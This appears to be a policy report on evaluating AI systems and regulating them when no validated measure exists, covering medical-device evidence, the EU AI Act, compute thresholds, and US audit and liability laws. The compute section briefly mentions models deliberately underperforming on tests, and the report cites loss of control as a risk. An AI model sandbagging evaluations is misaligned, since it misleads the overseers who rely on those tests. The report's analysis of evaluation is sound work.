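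A Swedish trial of newer software produced much better evidence. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, with two radiologists per mammogram, or to screening in which AI decided which images needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, against 5.0 in the other, and did 44% less reading. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. The AI group had 1.55 of these per 1,000 women, and the other group had 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. It will take longer to find out whether it saves lives.

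Few devices have evidence like this. Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data from past patients. For 93, they reported no test at more than one site, although performance can vary between hospitals, as it did for the sepsis models. A later review by Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices. Makers may have given the FDA more evidence than they published, but hospitals can't check the unpublished evidence.

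A maker that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new authorisation. Since 2022, US law has also let makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and the likely effects on patients. The maker can then release those versions without seeking authorisation again. An imaging company could promise to retrain its software on scans from a new machine and to withhold the update if sensitivity fell below a stated level. A change outside the plan would still need a new review.

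### What the three cases have in common

Six conditions make these measurements usable:

- The task has limits.
- Somebody can establish the right answer.
- Somebody counts what happens in use.
- A human or existing method provides a baseline.
- A body other than the seller holds the test or the data.
- There are enough cases to estimate the error.

None of the three fields fully meets all six conditions. Border officials notice when a gate rejects a genuine passport, but they have no count of the impostors who get through. No independent body holds the mileage data for driverless cars. Imaging devices have plenty of test images but too little data on what happened to patients. Each gap weakens a particular claim, and an official who knows about the gap can limit the claim to what the evidence supports.

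A general-purpose chatbot or software agent does much worse on the same list. Either could do better in a narrow deployment, such as a chatbot that answers only questions about combining common medicines or an agent that only updates the libraries a program depends on.

| Condition | General chatbot | Medicines chatbot | General software agent | Library-updating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited task | No | Yes, if it reliably declines other questions | No | Yes, if its permissions enforce the limits |
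| Right answer | For some questions | Mostly, from pharmacists | For some tasks | Partly, from the program's own tests |
| Outcome counted | Rarely | Only if somebody follows up users | Rarely | Yes, engineers can count updates they undo |
| Baseline | No single one | Pharmacists | No single one | Engineers doing the same updates |
| Independent holder of the test | Only for particular benchmarks | Not yet | Only for particular benchmarks | Not yet |
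| Enough cases | Not for every use | Yes for wrong answers, perhaps not for deaths | Not for every use | Yes for broken programs, perhaps not for security holes |

The first row is already a problem for the general products. Until somebody limits the task, nobody can say which answers are right, whom to use as a baseline or how many cases are enough. Even a company with a billion conversations can't tell whether it has enough cases of a use it hasn't identified.

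A usable measurement is closer for the narrow agent than for the medicines chatbot, because the employer sees the agent's results. Engineers usually find out when an update breaks a program, and they reverse the update. But if a chatbot gives dangerous advice about two medicines, the user may end up in a hospital where the staff don't know a chatbot was involved. Researchers could ask a sample of consenting users a week later what they took and how they felt, but this would be expensive, and people with bad outcomes might be the least likely to reply.

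The easiest condition to add is having an outside body hold the test, since that requires money and authority more than new science. A pharmacists' association could keep a private set of medicine questions, much as NIST keeps its photographs. The hypothetical triage assistant would meet most of the other conditions, but no outside body holds reference cases for it either.

### How long other fields took

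Testing regimes for drugs, medical devices and cars developed slowly, usually after people had died. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on case studies by experts in eight fields, reports that strict testing before release often followed well-documented failures.

| US law | What prompted it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1938 | A medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people | Evidence of safety before sale |
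| Drugs, 1962 | Thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mainly in Europe | Evidence that the drug works |
| Cars, 1966 | Deaths rose, and Ralph Nader and others campaigned for safer designs | National safety standards |
| Medical devices, 1976 | A contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, caused serious infections and deaths | Review of the riskiest devices before sale |

The first national drug law dates from 1906, but makers didn't have to show that their drugs worked until a 1962 law required it. Thousands of older drugs were already on the market by then, and the FDA was still reviewing them in the 1980s.

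*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI from this history. Measures have to track what happens in the real world, and evaluators have to keep revising them. Car safety once meant educating drivers and punishing drunk ones. It later came to include how well a car protects its occupants in a crash and then, in Europe, the harm it does to pedestrians and cyclists. Monitoring after release matters too. An American database of side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, and officials then changed their dosage advice for the group most affected, boys aged 12 to 17.

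They also argue that somebody has to pay for institutions. Running HELM, a Stanford collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took about 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. That seems expensive compared with older benchmarks that ran on a laptop, but it is a tiny fraction of what a large drug trial costs, and HELM didn't follow any users.

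In Carpenter's view, the FDA's power to refuse a drug keeps bad drugs off the market and also leads companies, which run the trials themselves, to run more randomised trials than they otherwise would. The FDA also approves a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose, which is close to the idea of a domain. AI developers face nothing comparable for most products, so unsurprisingly they produce benchmark scores and few trials, which cost more.

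### Whether the comparison misleads

Critics of these analogies say that an AI model does thousands of things and its maker may replace it within months, unlike a pill, which does one thing and stays the same for decades. Weidinger and colleagues accept much of this, noting that developers deliberately leave generative AI open-ended, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that people may form evolving relationships with a chatbot. Microsoft concedes in its review that no analogy fits perfectly.

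They reply that these difficulties make better evaluation more necessary, and that evaluators should study how systems behave in particular settings. The experts on genome editing and nanoscience in Microsoft's review had faced the same problem, finding it hard to set limits on risk in the abstract but easier once the technology had a particular use. Limits are also easier to set for AI in a single narrow deployment, but not for an unrestricted chatbot.

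At least some kinds of test can measure progress even when the technology changes rapidly. Between 2014 and 2018, developers of face-recognition software switched to neural networks, and NIST reported that the share of failed searches fell from about 4% to 0.2%. NIST could measure the improvement because the photographs and the question stayed much the same, even though the technology had changed almost completely.

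Outcomes that take years to appear are harder to measure. Chad Atalla, a Microsoft scientist who works on AI evaluation, says in the company's podcast that developers can't realistically put each model through the equivalent of a large drug trial before release. Atalla would fund long studies in the background, and notes that social media's effects on mental health took a long time to understand. By the time such a study finished, its participants would have used a dozen versions of the product. Waymo deals with this by pooling the miles from all its software releases, which gives it enough crashes to analyse but can hide a recent release that is worse than the rest. Chatbot researchers would probably have to pool versions too, and a user's experience in the first year might be a poor guide to the model on sale in the fifth.

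## Writing and enforcing rules without a validated measure

Without waiting for long studies, the European Union and several American states have passed laws that require AI systems to be accurate enough or require developers to keep catastrophic risks under control. Nobody has agreed how to measure either, so officials rely on things they can check, such as how much computing power a developer used and which documents it published.

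### "Appropriate" accuracy in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts heavy duties on makers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for emergency patient triage, so the Act would cover the invented triage assistant. *Article 15* requires makers to design such systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to state the accuracy, and the metric used, in the instructions. It sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

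Leaving out the number makes sense, because no single figure would suit both a triage assistant and a program that sorts job applications. Leaving out the method is a bigger problem, because it lets vendors choose the metric. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients are urgent. A useful assistant flags 90 of them and correctly tells 720 of the other 900 to wait, so its accuracy is 81%. A program that tells everybody to wait is useless, but its vendor could truthfully report an accuracy of 90%.

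The European Commission's *Recital 74* connects these future benchmarks to legal metrology, the law that governs instruments such as shop scales. An inspector can check a scale by weighing a certified one-kilogram weight and comparing the error with a legal limit, but inspectors of AI systems have no equivalent certified reference or legal limit on error.

Technical standards were supposed to fill this gap. The law presumes that a company following an official European standard complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. In 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission then proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready. Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) for the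 uses that the Act itself lists, and 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The triage assistant could fall under either date, depending on how officials classify it.

Until the standards are published, a vendor can't easily tell whether it complies. Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Suppose the triage assistant keeps the same marking for 82% of reworded notes, and another year of work would raise that to 85%. The vendor's lawyers can't say whether the law requires the extra year. A competitor could stop at 75% in good faith, and an inspector would have no agreed basis for accepting one product and rejecting the other.

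The article has separate provisions for accidental errors and deliberate attacks, which need different tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares both sets of provisions with machine learning research to help the people who must write the standards and benchmarks.

### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

For general-purpose models, the AI Act starts from a number that developers can calculate. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These are basic calculations, such as multiplying two numbers. A common estimate of the total is:

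*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Compute has advantages as a legal test. A developer knows the figure before training starts, an inspector can check it against hardware records, and deliberate underperformance on tests doesn't change it. But compute measures what went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train today is well above the threshold, but two years later an equally capable model would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and fall below it.

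The threshold can also cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold, using measures of capability, or giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

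California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). They also apply many duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue shows who can afford to comply, but a small company could also build a dangerous model.

Legislators can reasonably use compute to decide which developers must test their models, as long as they keep the threshold up to date. But compute is almost useless for judging whether anyone should rely on a system for a particular job. For example, a small model built only for triage could harm more patients than a much larger chatbot that no hospital uses.

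### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires their evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects the model's behaviour in the test rather than a flaw in the test. The appendix that lists these requirements doesn't explain how to demonstrate them or how much of each is enough.

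RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help, drawn from fields including psychology, economics and biology. RAND published it ten weeks before the Code made the three properties a commitment, so developers were promising to meet these requirements while researchers were still working out how to do so.

The Code is more specific about testing effort. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and testers must work as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as a likely attacker would. Developers also need qualified outside evaluators. If they can't find any after an early search, they may proceed without them, but they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These provisions make careless testing less likely, but a well-funded team that spends 20 days on an evaluation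 can still use a poor test.

Under one exemption, a developer could benefit from choosing favourable tests. It can skip the outside evaluation of a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant lightweight benchmarks, where a higher score means a greater ability to do something dangerous.

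Suppose the reference model correctly answers 50% of such questions and the new model 55%. With 200 questions per benchmark, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 points. If the developer treats an increase of up to 1 point as negligible, the new model has a 21% chance of passing any one benchmark. A developer that ran ten independent benchmarks and reported only the two most favourable would have about a two-in-three chance of making the new model look no more dangerous than the reference model.

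Reporting all ten would almost certainly reveal the increase. But a new model exactly as capable as the reference would have only a 58% chance of passing each benchmark, and would pass all ten less than 1% of the time. Even an honest developer therefore has a reason to use few benchmarks. The Code tells developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but doesn't specify the width. It also rules out the exemption if developers know of other differences that would materially increase the risk. Regulators could prevent much of the problem by requiring developers to name the benchmarks and the margin before running any tests.

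### Audits in California and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may offer the audits it covers. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A draft from March 2026, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), did not include that qualifier.

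The exception is realistic, but it lets auditors use their own methods wherever standards are missing. The law partly makes up for this by requiring auditors to describe the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. Each report must also list the audit's limitations, including important gaps in the evidence, so a company that commissioned an audit could at least find out what it left out.

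The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. Under the enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and metrics, and no company has to hire a verification organization. A June 2026 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would also have set up a commission to write two standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a higher one for systems that go well beyond it.

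The final version does not include the commission or either standard. Legislators also changed what an audit examines. An earlier text would have had auditors assess whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the law as passed, they assess the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and called the laws a small step towards one.

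Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These harm thresholds are specific, but auditors have no agreed method for estimating the probability of such an event, and the definition sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk.

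The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. It adds that New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, which negotiators then removed.

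Suppose a developer commits in its framework to holding back any model that scores above 80% on 50 questions about dangerous biology. Its new model scores 74%. The auditor confirms that staff ran the test before release, recorded the score correctly and got the right executive's signature, and reports full compliance. But with 50 questions, the margin of error is about ±12 points, so the model's true score could be above 80%. The questions also might not cover the practical help an attacker would need most. The audit is still useful because it would catch a developer that skipped the test or altered the score, but it wouldn't show whether the model is safe.

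The law also relies on auditors, whose profession barely exists. According to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the Illinois legislator John Curran said of an earlier draft, "I don't see anything that would prohibit my next-door neighbor" from auditing. Legislators then added requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* asks for demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models, but it doesn't require an exam or a licence.

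### Federal assessments and purchases

The US government has a voluntary, mostly secret programme for assessing advanced models. The administration promised it in a June 2026 executive order and by September was facing criticism for keeping the details private, according to MLex (2026). A developer could truthfully say that its model had completed a federal assessment, but a buyer would have no way to find out what the assessment involved.

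In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require transparency and outside audits from developers of the most advanced models, and would override state laws that impose new duties in the same areas. The bill had not advanced by September. National rules could make audits easier to compare, but they would stop states from trying different methods while nobody knows which works best.

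Federal agencies already have stricter rules for the AI they use themselves. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) contrasts these rules with the experience of a leading law school that was about to license a new AI platform. The contract barred the school from any "test or review" of the product, and negotiators removed the clause only at the last minute. If a federal agency accepted such a clause for a high-stakes system, the contract would conflict with government purchasing requirements.

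In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI under conditions that reflect real use before using it. Someone independent within the agency must review the assessment of the system's likely effects, and staff must keep monitoring the system. Agencies also need plans that define measurable outcomes for contractors.

These rules don't set a common pass mark, but a buyer needs one less than a regulator does. A regulator that bans a product has to defend the ban against the vendor's objections, while a buyer can choose another product or write its own standard into the contract. For example, a public hospital could agree to pay the triage vendor in full only if follow-up of 6,300 patients marked "can wait" found no more than two who had needed urgent care.

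Ho and colleagues argue that older American laws on agencies' performance, evidence and purchasing already supply much of the authority for such evaluations. The bigger obstacles are finding independent evaluators and paying them. Agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024 and classed more than a tenth as affecting people's rights or safety, so evaluating each of these thoroughly just once would take more than 170 studies. Purchasing rules also don't protect people who use products the government hasn't bought.

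### Blocking a product and proving fault

Suppose the triage vendor declares an accuracy of 92%, based on 500 of its own cases. A national authority tests the assistant on 500 different cases and gets 87%. The 5-point gap has a margin of error of ±3.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The vendor replies that the authority used harder cases, and without a shared set of cases neither side can prove its point. Even if the authority shows that 87% is the right figure, it still has to persuade a court that 87% isn't "appropriate". A cautious official might leave the product on sale and ask for clearer instructions instead.

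The lack of a measure can also make it harder for injured patients or their families to win in court. Suppose the assistant marks a man with a heart attack "can wait", and he dies in the waiting room. That error alone doesn't prove that the assistant was defective, because even an assistant that stays within its error limit will mark some patients wrongly. The family could try to show that the true error rate is above the limit, but they would need the records of thousands of other patients, which the hospital and the vendor control.

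An early version of SB 813 would have made this harder by giving developers a defence against such claims if an approved organisation had certified their system. Legislators weakened the defence to a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut, and then dropped it. Under the enacted law, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That is the better rule while audits rest on unvalidated methods, because lawsuits are one way people might discover that a certificate was worthless.

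The EU's revised Product Liability Directive eases the burden of proof. It covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one unless the company can rebut it. This helps the family without measuring anything, but the judge must still choose between the two sides' experts to decide whether a defect is likely.

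### What the substitutes assume about measurement

Each substitute for a measured trust level still depends on somebody measuring something.

| Substitute | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Process duties | A developer must write and follow a risk framework | Companies with good procedures build safer systems |
| Disclosure | A developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments | Readers can interpret the results and compare them |
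| Structured safety argument | A carmaker argues from evidence that its driverless vehicle is safe enough | The evidence for each step is sound, and the steps fit together |
| Staged release | A hospital tries the triage assistant in one department first | Staff notice failures and can withdraw the product in time |
| Liability and insurance | A vendor pays for harm and buys cover against claims | Courts can trace the harm, and insurers can estimate how often it will happen |

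Process duties need the least measurement, because an inspector only has to check what a company did. They also give the weakest assurance, since few people have tested whether the procedures prevent harm. Disclosure gives more assurance if companies publish their methods as well as their conclusions. Two developers could both report a "low" biological risk, one after 50 multiple-choice questions and the other after an experiment with 100 novices in a laboratory, and a reader who saw only the summaries wouldn't know that the evidence differed.

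A structured argument lays out its reasoning, so critics can challenge a particular step. But the doubts about each step add up. If an argument depends on five independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. One common claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is convincing only if the testers tried hard enough to bring that ability out.

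Staged release produces evidence as it goes. After *n* patients with no failures, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*. If the next stage is *k* times as large, the expected number of failures in it could still be as high as:

*(3/n) × kn = 3k*

Going from 1,000 patients to 10,000 therefore risks up to about 30 failures, even after a first stage with no failures. Doubling the number of patients each time risks up to about 6 failures per stage, but takes more stages. Expanding in stages suits the triage assistant, which the hospital can switch off, much better than a downloadable model, whose copies the developer can't recall.

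Liability gives vendors a reason to measure their own products, and insurers use those measurements to set premiums. Suppose the triage assistant makes 44 wrong markings a year in one department, and one in 50 leads to a successful claim of $500,000. The insurer should expect to pay about $440,000 a year, or $1.3 million if the true failure rate is three times as high. The insurer therefore needs to know the same failure rate as the regulator, although it can correct a mistake after a few years of claims. Insurers have no such claims history for catastrophic risks. One failure could also harm the customers of hundreds of insured companies at once, and the vendor might go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone.

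### The case for waiting

Trade associations argued during the Illinois debate that the rules were premature. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) told legislators that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for safety audits of the most advanced models. CCIA's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) made much the same point. Their factual claims are largely right. NIST's measurement specialists have said that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured.

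NetChoice also argued that companies couldn't comply with such a law but would face penalties of up to $3 million. This objection is fair for vague terms such as "meaningful human oversight". It is weaker for the audit itself, because auditors in other industries routinely check whether a company followed its written procedures. The objection is therefore strongest against laws that require a particular level of safety, and the Illinois audit doesn't require one.

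The case for waiting also depends on the assumption that a bad rule would do more harm than a delay. The EU's compute threshold supports this assumption. It was chosen for the models of 2023 and was still in force in 2026, after experts and governments had asked for a change. The software association BSA, quoted by MLex, similarly warned that California was creating an audit system before the infrastructure for it existed, and wanted the state to build on national and international standards.

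The best argument against waiting is that it doesn't produce the evidence, since the companies hold the models, the usage records and many of the incident reports. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It points to earlier debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industry used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This history doesn't show that today's trade associations are wrong about audits, but anyone who wants legislators to wait should be able to say what evidence would be enough, who will collect it and by when.

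### The case for rules that produce evidence

Other researchers want early rules designed to produce the missing evidence. In a 2025 *Science* paper, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should follow evidence and also speed up its production. They recommended that policymakers encourage evaluations before release, require more openness about safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals aimed at producing evidence.

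Anthropic took a similar view in 2024, according to the California committee. The company wrote that it wasn't obvious which standards would work, and that the way to find out was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also argued that governments should block models that fell short of high safety standards. That is a much stronger demand than the company's 2024 position, because blocking a model requires a test that can justify the decision.

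Companies hold most of the evidence, but they might not share it without a legal duty. Some have voluntarily published long safety reports and given outside evaluators access, but they can choose what to leave out. The law school's contract shows that a vendor may try to prevent testing altogether. Legal duties can change this, as they did when American law began to require evidence that drugs work.

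A badly designed reporting duty can produce years of reports that don't help answer any useful question. Illinois risks repeating the mistake US regulators made with driverless cars, when they required crash reports but not mileage. Under the Illinois bill, developers will have to report each critical safety incident within 72 hours, with the date, a short description and the reason it qualifies. The bill doesn't require them to report how much people used the model. If one developer reports two incidents and another reports ten, officials won't know whether the second model is more dangerous or just has five times as many users. Requiring usage figures in the same report would add very little work for developers.

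### Whether a test can ever assure safety

A third group doubts that regulators can ever use benchmarks to assure safety. Ho and colleagues point to weaknesses such as contamination, and add that a bar exam is a doubtful measure of legal reasoning. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Maria Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies of such weaknesses and questioned how much weight regulators should put on benchmark results.

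Three premises together justify the conclusion that passing a benchmark can't show that a general-purpose system is safe. The first is that developers will train for any test a regulator uses. Keeping the questions private and changing them often weakens this premise but doesn't refute it. The second is that no fixed test can cover everything people do with a general-purpose system. This is plainly true, though it is much less of a problem for a product with one job. The third is that the worst failures are too rare to count before release, which follows from the number of tests needed to observe them.

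Unvalidated tests can still be useful, because a test can reveal that a product is bad even if it can't prove that another is good. A driving test can't guarantee that a new driver will never crash, but it stops people who can't brake from getting a licence. If, in a well-run test, the invented triage assistant told 30 of 500 urgent patients to wait, a hospital wouldn't need a theory of clinical judgement to reject it.

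Regulators could build this difference into the rules by keeping products that fail off the market and allowing those that pass only a small, closely monitored release. Ho and colleagues recommend pilots, randomised trials and continued monitoring for much the same reason. Buyers might still treat a pass as a guarantee, as investors did with AAA ratings. An official certificate could reduce that danger by listing the uses and failures that the test didn't cover.
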